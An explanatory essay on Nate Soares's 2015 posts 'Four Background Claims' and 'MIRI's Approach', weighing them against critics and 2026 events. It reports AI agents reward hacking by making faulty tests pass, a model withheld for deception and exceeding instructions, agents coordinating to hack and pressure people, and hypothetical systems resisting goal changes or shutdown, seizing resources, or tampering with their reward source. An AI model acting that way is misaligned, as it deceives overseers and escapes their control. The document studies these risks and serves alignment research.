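# Nate Soares's 2015 Posts "Four Background Claims" and "MIRI's Approach"

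## Why were the posts written, and why did Soares expect machines to surpass people?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI beneficial. In July 2015 its executive director, Nate Soares, published two blog posts explaining why the institute existed and how it worked. "Four Background Claims" gives the premises behind MIRI's concern about AI. "MIRI's Approach" defends the choice to do mathematical theory years before anyone had a smarter-than-human machine to study. Somebody might share the concern but think the mathematics useless, or, less commonly, the reverse.

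The two posts were part of MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser. Soares had taken over at MIRI on 1 June, as he told Effective Altruism Forum readers when he invited their questions that month. MIRI had three researchers, with two more due to start that summer, and it wanted money to hire. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) gave donors five targets, from $250,000 for continued growth to $6 million for a second research team. MIRI (2015) listed thirteen explanatory posts for the drive, including "Four Background Claims" on 24 July and "MIRI's Approach" on 27 July. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, making it MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then. It met the second target ($500,000) but fell well short of the third ($1.5 million).

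Soares uses "general intelligence" informally to mean the ability to solve problems and achieve goals across very different domains. A superintelligence is a system much better than any human at solving problems in practically every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend.

MIRI's *Four Background Claims* argues that humans have general intelligence, that AI systems could come to have far more of it, that the decisions of such systems would shape the future, and that those decisions will not be good for people by default.

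### Claim 1: humans have general intelligence

Soares gives no formal definition of general intelligence. He explains that anybody who knew exactly what it was would be better able to program it. In the fundraiser announcement, he points instead to the human ability to acquire skills, invent science and deliberate. He claims that the term refers to a real phenomenon, which nobody in 2015 could reproduce in code.

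The rival view is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules. On this view, computers will improve at one narrow task after another, such as chess or driving, but will never become generally intelligent, because there is no such thing as general intelligence. Soares attributes versions of this view to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He argues that evolution filled the human brain with well-honed modules that differ only a little from those of other primates. That small difference let people pass innovations to one another, and the resulting culture accounts for the rest of the gap between humans and other primates. In his view, some people do better at almost everything because most tasks draw on many modules at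 once, so a person's scores on different tasks would correlate even if the modules varied independently. He thinks a machine that performs well over a wide range of tasks would need thousands of good modules, which no single idea supplies.

But Hanson writes that he has always found it plausible that machines will eventually do better than people at nearly all mental tasks. He expected the whole economy to get there by slow accumulation, perhaps over centuries. In 2019 he still put human-level AI at least a century away when he spoke to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system, or evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. He disagrees with Soares about how many separate things somebody has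 to get right.

Soares replies that humans readily master skills that were foreign to their ancestors and that natural selection did not select for, such as number theory and flying a helicopter. He grants that general intelligence presumably consists of several interacting faculties, but says that together they make humans far more versatile than chimpanzees.

This is a good answer to the bare claim that generality does not exist. It is weaker against Hanson, who can accept that humans are versatile but credit culture, since a student who learns calculus in a year takes over what many people needed centuries to work out. Claim 1 also includes Soares's view that a relatively short list of key insights might suffice to build a general machine. Human versatility cannot establish this, so he argues for it from evolution, most fully in his defence of claim 2.

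### Claim 2: machines could far exceed humans

Soares expected human-equivalent machine intelligence to arrive eventually, likely within a century, barring catastrophe, though he said he had no strong belief about the date. He also expected that machines could become significantly more intelligent than any human. He answered three objections.

One objection is that brains do something special that no computer can replicate. Soares responds that brains are physical systems. If certain versions of the Church-Turing thesis hold (roughly, that a computer can in principle calculate whatever any physical process can), then a computer can reproduce a brain's input and output behaviour. And if people have some feature that computers lack, such as subjective experience, it matters for his purpose only if lacking it stops a machine from solving problems. This answers the claim that replication is impossible,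 but a calculation that is possible in principle may still be hopelessly slow in practice.

Another objection concedes the possibility and says that the algorithms are so complex that nobody will program them for many centuries. Here Soares brings in evolution:

1. The genus *Homo* diverged from other genera only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection.
2. That time was enough to produce the cognitive advantages of humans.
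3. So whatever sets humans apart from less intelligent species is not extremely complicated, and chimpanzees must already have the building blocks.
4. Dolphins are fairly intelligent too, so the building blocks probably go back to the mouse-sized common ancestor of dolphins and humans.
5. A sceptic must therefore hold that even mouse-level intelligence will take many centuries to replicate, and the recent progress of AI makes that hard to believe.

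The figure of 2.8 million years is the age of the human genus. The split from the chimpanzee line is about twice as old, but correcting this small error does little to weaken the argument.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) had already raised a more serious problem, an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ life-bearing planets, the inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had produced it. Observers can only find themselves where intelligence has arisen, so we cannot infer how likely it was to evolve from the mere fact that it did.

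How much this matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10; on tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1000. Someone finds herself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of all the observers there are. She was certain to be in one of those rooms on heads and had a 1 in 100 chance on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she also gives more weight to worlds with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before she considers her room number, so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is one half.

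Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption gives a 10¹⁰⁰⁰-fold boost to the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, which would outweigh almost any evidence. Some will find such a strong result suspicious. The Self-Sampling Assumption gives no such boost, and anyone who relies on it has to look for evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee.

Shulman and Bostrom find evidence in animals that evolved intelligence separately from humans. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants evolved these abilities separately too. Humans could have existed without any of this happening, so evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was probably not very hard.

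The timing of human evolution also suggests that there were not hundreds of hard steps. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which Earth can support life. On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds, the steps are spread over that period as if at random, so the chance that all *n* of them occur within the first fraction *f* of the period is *f*ⁿ. Humans appeared after about four-fifths of Earth's habitable period. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, with seven hard steps, but close to zero with hundreds. Similar reasoning makes Shulman and Bostrom highly confident that the human line has passed through no more than one hard step since it split from the chimpanzee line about six million years ago.

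One hard step is still allowed, though, and it could be the one that matters. In this model, the time a hard step took doesn't show how hard it was. Given that it succeeded, a step with an expected wait of a trillion years looks as quick as one with an expected wait of ten billion. So the short interval Soares relies on could reflect an easy improvement or a huge stroke of luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman left open the possibility that human intelligence is a hard step up from the level of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. He also listed the possibility that the ancient common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

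The possibility that evolution got lucky weakens Soares's argument less than it seems to. His argument requires that whatever sets humans apart be simple, and a lucky step can be simple. A mutation may be unlikely to arise under blind selection and still take little to describe, and an engineer who knew what to look for would not need the luck. The possibility that our ancestors' brains were already extensible is a more serious problem. Researchers might match a mouse's abilities with a design that can't be extended, much as chess programs beat people at chess with methods that do not carry over to other tasks.

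The argument also assumes that engineers are good enough at finding what evolution found, which evolution itself cannot show. Engineers could not avoid this assumption by simulating evolution outright, because that required far too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, before any savings from cleverer search, while the best supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁶. They conclude that Self-Sampling offers a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support for the argument. That seems about right for Soares's version too. It makes "many centuries" hard to defend, but it does not establish how many insights are missing. In his June question session, Soares listed that number first among the strategically important uncertainties about the path to AI.

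The last objection is that humans are already close to the limit of physically possible intelligence. Soares thinks this would be as surprising as aeroplanes being unable to outfly birds. Physics seems to permit simulating a human brain at thousands of times normal speed. At a thousand times normal speed, a simulated team would do a year of thinking in under nine hours.

Some people answer that thinking is not the bottleneck, because researchers must wait for physical experiments. If experiments that nobody can hurry take up a tenth of a project's time, doing everything else a thousand times faster makes the project only about ten times faster, and thinking faster still adds little. Soares counters that many experiments can go faster, and that a sped-up team would quickly build itself better tools. He has a hard time believing that such a team would fail to outperform its normal-speed counterparts.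 He is surely right, but superintelligence requires more than that. It requires a large lead in practically every field, and speed alone might not give one in a field such as drug testing, where patients take months to respond. Soares ultimately relies on a further expectation, for which he offers little argument, that machines could also be *better* reasoners, doing more than humans with the same computing resources.

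### The two claims in late 2026

When MIRI later summarised the 2015 posts, it added to claim 1 that humans are generally intelligent "but present-day AI systems are not". That addition is out of date. OpenAI describes a single model, GPT-6 Astra, that fills in online forms, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed to be unfamiliar to players. This is close to Soares's own test, mastery of foreign domains. The view that computers would never acquire generality, as Soares described it, has turned out to be wrong.

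The most striking results are in mathematics. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and two organisations that work on the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude did not work alone, but the proof settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for 167 years. Mathematicians also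 don't have to wait for laboratory results, so the experimental bottleneck is a reason to expect machines to pull ahead early in mathematics.

Models have fallen short on ordinary work, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried them on jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

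Epoch is one small employer judging by its own standard, and a model that gets two-thirds of the way through such different jobs is clearly fairly general. Still, a system that falls short of competent staff at their daily work is not a superintelligence. Ability also varies by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The stronger half of claim 2 has come true in some fields and remains a forecast in the rest. Hanson's estimate of a century or more looks much too long.

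It is debatable whether generality came from a few insights or from scale. Soares can point to how few general ideas underlie current models. Engineers train a large neural network to predict text, then reward it for good answers, and much the same method produces models that can translate, program and write proofs, without anyone writing thousands of modules by hand. Hanson can point to his 2014 remark that most software innovation follows from cheaper hardware, which makes existing good ideas workable. Neural networks are decades old, and they became general only after companies used enormous amounts of computing power and human-written text to train them. He might add that training could have produced the thousands of modules inside the network without anyone designing them.

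New ideas and scale were both needed, and their relative importance is hard to judge because many of the ideas proved useful only at scale. Soares looks closer to the truth than Hanson about how many things people had to invent, while Hanson looks closer about what would make those inventions useful.

Neither man described how it would happen. Soares wrote that intelligence looked like something "we will be able to comprehend and program into machines". Engineers went on to build general systems while still lacking the exact account of general intelligence that he thought would help. His evolutionary argument allowed for this, since natural selection had produced intelligence by search, without any understanding. In June 2015 a reader asked him about the possibility that mainstream research would continue by trial and error and eventually succeed that way, which Soares called a tough question.

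## Why did he think such machines would shape the future, and not for the good by default?

Soares's third claim is that highly intelligent machines will shape the future. Being far better than people at solving problems would not guarantee a machine much influence, since people might keep tight control of it or it might do better by cooperating with them. His fourth claim is that the results will not be good for people unless somebody does extra technical work to make them so.

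### Claim 3: their decisions will shape the future

People use their intelligence to make tools and plans, which they use to remake their surroundings. In MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, Soares expects more intelligent systems to be better at this, so they could end up with much more control over the future than humans have.

Soares considers the objection that an AI system, however intelligent, could never out-compete humanity as a whole, so it would have to work with us and join our economy. He grants this for the early stages, when a system with the job of collecting stamps would probably start by earning money to buy them. But a selfish actor trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking. In his extreme example, the system develops nanomachines and turns as much matter as it can, including money and people, into stamps.

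Suppose, with invented numbers, that trading with humans is worth 60 to the system, and that seizing what they own is worth 100 minus whatever the system loses in the conflict. While the system is weak and would lose 70, seizure yields only 30, so it trades. Once it is strong enough to lose only 10, seizure yields 90, so it seizes. It switches when the expected loss falls below 40. Its goal is the same throughout, so years of honest dealing while it was weak would be weak evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

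Soares's reply therefore depends on a decisive advantage, a technological or strategic lead so large that rivals can no longer constrain whoever holds it. Without one, an AI system would still lose a lot by fighting, and the objection would hold. He calls this his most uncertain claim, but still expects that an AI system could gain such a lead.

Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, instead disputes the value of trade. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, then get jobs and exchange their labour for property. He argues that the world is not zero-sum and that both sides gain from scale and specialisation. If those gains raised the value of trade from 60 to 95, the system would trade even when conflict cost only 10. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, but this only shows that trading beats leaving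 each other alone. A sufficiently strong system might do better still by taking the land and energy that keep people alive and using them to run more machines.

Soares argues that a machine that did science faster or better than people could quickly gain a decisive advantage, for itself or for its operators, especially if it could manipulate people, acquire hardware, copy itself or improve its own software. His reasons are that the side with better technology has often dominated in conflicts between human groups, that many undeveloped technologies seem possible, and that humans coordinate slowly and poorly compared with what distributed software could do.

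These reasons make it plausible that one system could pull ahead of humanity if people have nothing comparable. They are weaker if several companies have systems of similar ability, because each system would then have to overcome the others too. But Soares made his claim harder to defend than necessary, because claim 3 doesn't strictly require a decisive advantage. If people hand more and more decisions to many competing systems because the systems decide better, those decisions will shape the future even if no system defeats anyone.

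The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will give up control in this way. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they say depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and can restrict, monitor and audit the systems they use. Soares, by contrast, assumes that a capable enough system could get power without anybody granting it.

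Events in 2026 support both sides. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Coordinated software and pressure on people are both on Soares's list, and the agents used them despite restrictions. But neither incident came close to a decisive advantage. And in September, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI decided on safety grounds not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep. The broad form of claim 3 looks likely if machines keep improving, but a decisive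 advantage for one system is still speculative.

### Claim 4: they will not be beneficial by default

Soares says a sufficiently intelligent system would understand our intentions, but that this does not mean it would act on them. Some people expect a smarter AI to be better at both working out our values and acting on them, because they think humans have become more peaceful and tolerant as they have become smarter.

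Soares argues that a system able to rewrite its own goals can only use its current goals to decide whether to do so. He imagines a system whose goal is a future in which cancer is cured. One part of it predicts what the world would look like after each possible action. Another part ranks these outcomes, and the system takes the actions that lead to the highest-ranked ones. It evaluates changing its goal in the same way as any other action.

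Suppose the system predicts a 90% chance of a cure if it keeps its goal, and 70% if it adopts a kinder goal that rules out dangerous experiments on people. (These numbers are also invented.) Its current goal ranks adopting the kinder one as a worse plan for curing cancer. The system may correctly predict that its designers would prefer the kinder goal, but that doesn't change the ranking. Soares adds that the shortest path to a cure might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tried to alter the system, since altering it would slow it down.

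Soares refers readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for more. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and follow them, a system could be highly intelligent in this sense and lack whatever else full rationality requires. He then argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them.

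Bostrom allows for exceptions that Soares's short version leaves out. An agent might change its final goals because other people care what they are, because it has a goal about its own goals (such as becoming compassionate), or because storing part of them takes too many resources. It might also change them to make itself trustworthy. This last exception matters for the trade argument, because a weak system that needed trading partners could adopt keeping its agreements as a final goal and let others verify this. By Soares's own reasoning, it would then protect that goal after it became strong, and would go on trading even when seizure would yield 90 and trade only 60. The difficulty is verifying the change, because a system that only pretended to change would get the same deals.

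By the argument so far, AI systems tend to keep their goals, which is good if their first goals are good. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not how easy it would be to give a system any particular goal. Whether AI is beneficial "by default" therefore depends on where its goals come from. Soares wrote in 2015 that "computers do exactly what you programmed them to do", so anyone who wants a machine to be compassionate has to program compassion into it.

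### From programmed goals to grown ones

That line is true of present models only in a sense that doesn't help much. The computer executes its code as written, but the code that runs a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers and contains no statement of a goal. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model's outputs score better. If the resulting model has goals, nobody wrote them in by hand.

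In the cancer example, the programmers' one mistake is specifying the wrong goal. With training, developers may reward the wrong thing, but they may also reward the right thing and still get a model that has learned something else that scores equally well.

Soares was already making the second point in a 2017 talk at Google. Natural selection optimised human brains only for genetic fitness, yet people value love, beauty and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control. He warned that a system trained as a black box could similarly acquire a goal that matches its designers' goal during training but departs from it when the system has more options.

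The same talk restated the case for concern as four new propositions:

- A system's goals and its capabilities are independent of each other.
- Most goals, if a system pursues them hard enough, favour strategies that bring it into conflict with people, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.
- General-purpose AI systems will probably make large and rapid gains in capability.
- Aligning advanced systems with our interests looks difficult.

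The first two claims of 2015, that humans have a general ability to solve problems and that machines could become much more intelligent than humans, are now background assumptions. The propositions about conflict and rapid gains together replace claim 3, that such machines would shape the future. The proposition about difficulty is stronger than claim 4, that they would not be beneficial by default, since something can fail to happen by default and still be easy to arrange, like fastening a seat belt. Soares said he thought alignment was difficult mainly because he had tried to solve the problems. He also compared it to building a space probe, which engineers can repair from Earth only if the parts that receive repairs already work.

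In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts a model's numbers, but not what the finished numbers do. This describes present systems better than the 2015 account does, and it is more worrying in one respect, because nobody can look up the goal to check it. But it also undercuts the remark about compassion, because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may pick up some human concern for others that nobody programmed in.

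It is uncertain how reassuring this is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) describes its author becoming less worried over about five years, primarily because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. But the author still guesses that only 10–20% of the work of alignment is done, and doubts that it will be finished in time.

### Barnett's objection

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argues that language models should make MIRI more optimistic. Barnett explicitly rejects a cruder version that people often give, which is that MIRI was wrong because it said AI would fail to understand human values and GPT-4 understands them. Soares's 2015 post is enough to refute that version.

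Barnett's own claim is about specifying values. He says MIRI expected two separate difficulties: producing a function that people could use to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and making an AI care about that function. An AI that merely understood human values would not provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what its users mean, so he concludes that the first difficulty was smaller than MIRI had thought. As evidence of what MIRI expected, Barnett cites the 2017 talk, in which Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as a realistic picture of AI. The broom floods the room after being told to fill a cauldron.

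Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why a system might predict human approval well without preferring what humans approve of. A system that reasons badly about one subject will probably do badly at others, so training for good performance corrects its false beliefs. But a system with accurate beliefs and the wrong goal can perform just as well as one with the right goal.

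A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers can use training to punish whatever they choose, including bad conduct. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that developers try to train to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but which ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds will best serve its real goal, it will behave like an AI that wants diamonds, and training will not distinguish between the two. The reply is strong in principle, but it does not show how often training produces such a system.

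Soares denied that ordinary people can directly identify what is worth optimising for in a form suitable for a superintelligence. On that view, matching ordinary human judgement is not enough.

Barnett seems right about the narrower point. Yudkowsky's reply concerns superintelligence, whereas GPT-4 had a usable grasp of human values long before any superintelligence existed. Barnett also quotes Bensinger conceding that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early. Soares wrote in 2015 that programmers must know how to make a system take their intentions into account as well as carry them out. Getting a system to take intentions into account has turned out easier than that suggests. This weakens claim 4 only slightly, though, because a model can give excellent answers about ethics and still cheat when cheating is rewarded.

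### How present models behave

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in March that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, across multiple measures (Barak, 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*). He also sees no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use models to monitor other models. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly to match the higher stakes. The unsolved problems he lists include dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend. His graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions rather than plot data.

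MIRI's own report, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), is more pessimistic. It finds that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways and increasingly cheat on tests. Both could be right if models misbehave less often but more cleverly.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear case of alignment failing to keep up. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model in October to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception. Ray adds that it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. A leading company was trying to make a well-behaved model and instead produced one that behaved this way, though its tests caught the problem before release.

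The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), in which Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid told agents not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

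Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, and most of the effect came from what that record contained:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, plus a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
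| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

The agents may have taken acceptance as a sign that their operators didn't mind, which would be a mistake about what people wanted. The results partly support this explanation. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But most agents still copied, and a third cheated even after the reviewer's rejections. They had the rule in their instructions and broke it, which is the gap between understanding and acting that Soares described. This doesn't necessarily mean that they had a settled goal of their own, because they had also seen code in the record that passed the test, and language models readily copy solutions that they see.

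Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

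These were all programming tasks, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But cheating can also start and spread without being planted. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick had spread through the group, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

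Not every model behaves this way. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, the result would fit Soares's view that good behaviour takes deliberate work, and would show that such work can succeed, at least on a task like this one. However, Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

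## Why did MIRI put theory before experiment?

Somebody could accept all four background claims and still think alignment research should wait until there are more capable machines to experiment on. The claims imply that the problem is important, but they don't show that anyone can usefully work on it years in advance, or that mathematics is the way to do it. Soares argues for both in *MIRI's Approach*.

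MIRI concentrated on smarter-than-human software built from scratch rather than on brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer. Soares expected somebody to work out the brain's algorithms and use them in other software before emulation succeeded. But he found it quite plausible that the first superintelligent systems would not be human-designed software, and he endorsed research on the other routes. MIRI's work was also almost entirely technical. Soares thought AI was a global coordination problem too, because developers have short-term reasons to cut corners, but he left that problem to others.

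### How MIRI chose its problems

MIRI asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Suppose they had unlimited computing power and wanted to build a machine with a very simple goal. If they still didn't know how, they couldn't blame slow computers or the complexity of human values, and were probably missing some basic idea.

MIRI then kept the problems that were:

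- **tractable**, so that researchers could do productive mathematics on them straight away;
- **uncrowded**, so that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them anyway;
- **critical**, so that people could not safely hand them to a machine without solving them first.

The last filter matters because Soares expected AI systems to do much of the later technical work. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argues that a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor, but that nobody could safely ask a system with reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those reasons. MIRI also applied the uncrowded filter strictly. The agenda leaves out program verification (proving that software does what it should) mainly because many people were already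 studying it.

Soares thought few people would object to the filters. His controversial claim was that solving these problems would make AI safer whatever design turned out to work.

### Why testing was not enough

Soares considered extensive testing essential but not sufficient. Before anyone switched on a superintelligent system, he wanted to understand why it would find only satisfactory solutions. His example comes from a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

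The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. The algorithm repeatedly varied and recombined the best-scoring designs, and a computer set up each candidate circuit on a real board and scored its output. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

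Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they had become radios. The copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second each measurement took, which was enough for a good score.

Soares writes that the algorithm avoided the board's built-in capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's timing. But Bird and Layzell supplied only transistors, because they wanted an oscillator without capacitors. This doesn't affect his point that a powerful search can reach a high score in a way nobody thought of. Testing on a simulated board would not have revealed the danger, since programmers simulate only the features they think are relevant. Bird and Layzell make the same point about simulation. Some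 of their working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

However, the researchers discovered the radios through a fairly ordinary test, when they connected an oscilloscope and saw the frequency jumping about. It is also hard to see which theory would have helped, because even a perfect theory of evolutionary search would not include the fact that copper tracks pick up radio signals. The example shows that a single score is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that theory is the remedy. Soares also needs the premise that a superintelligent system's first serious failure could be impossible to undo, so that nobody would get the chance to run such a test afterwards. That premise comes from his third and fourth claims, and his case against relying on tests is only as strong as those claims.

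Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would tell engineers exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why that system should be expected to solve it. Explaining why a particular system works has to wait until the system exists, so MIRI started by trying to state the problem, which can be done earlier.

### The diamond problem

Soares asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and robotic factories. Its only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. He says that nobody knew how to program such a computer.

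*Diamond maximizer*, a page on the website Arbital, where Yudkowsky explained alignment problems, gives the reason for choosing diamond. Human values are complicated, so if people cannot give them to a machine, that complexity might be the whole explanation. Diamond has a short, clear definition, so if a diamond-making machine is still hard to specify, some of the difficulty must come from something else.

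The difficulty is surprising because researchers did know how to program a machine to maximise *reward*, given unlimited computing power. A program like that is a brute-force solution: it would solve the problem if anybody could run it, however impractical it is. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises reward by considering every computable hypothesis about its environment. Roughly, an agent of this kind works as follows:

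1. It treats every computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the environment responds to its actions.
2. It discards the programs that do not match what it has observed.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 1/2ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
4. It works out how much reward each program predicts for each possible action, and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

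Suppose that only two programs survive, one of 3 bits and one of 5. (Real ones would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 once they are scaled to add up to 1. With invented rewards, the choice between two actions looks like this:

| | Reward predicted by the 3-bit program (weight 0.8) | Reward predicted by the 5-bit program (weight 0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
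| Action A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Action B | 4 | 30 | 9.2 |

The agent picks action B, although the more likely hypothesis favours A. It doesn't need to know how either program works, because it uses only a number from each.

This is enough to answer questions about pictures or conversations by brute force, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the box that produces the scores. If it could, the highest-scoring plan would probably be to make the box give top scores forever. The Google DeepMind agents that exploited a faulty grader in 2026 did something similar on a small scale.

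The method fails for diamond because the agent receives no outside measure of how much diamond there is. It would have to look inside each program and count the carbon atoms in the future that program predicts. But the agent keeps any program that predicts its observations, whatever format the program uses to represent the world, so there is no general rule for finding the carbon. Rewarding the agent for *seeing* diamonds doesn't help, as Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains, because it could put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the agent did something useful for making diamonds, but Soares replies that a supervisor much less intelligent than the system will not always be able to steer it this way.

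An obvious fix is to allow only hypotheses that people can read. Arbital works through a version in which every hypothesis is a simulated universe of atoms and each carbon atom is marked with the number 6. The agent can then measure diamond directly by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

Then suppose that the agent's programmers knew about atoms but not what atoms are made of. When its experiments reveal protons and neutrons, none of its hypotheses can describe such a universe directly. Its best remaining hypothesis is that the real world consists of indivisible atoms, some of which form an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamond in that imaginary outer world and not care about diamond in ours.

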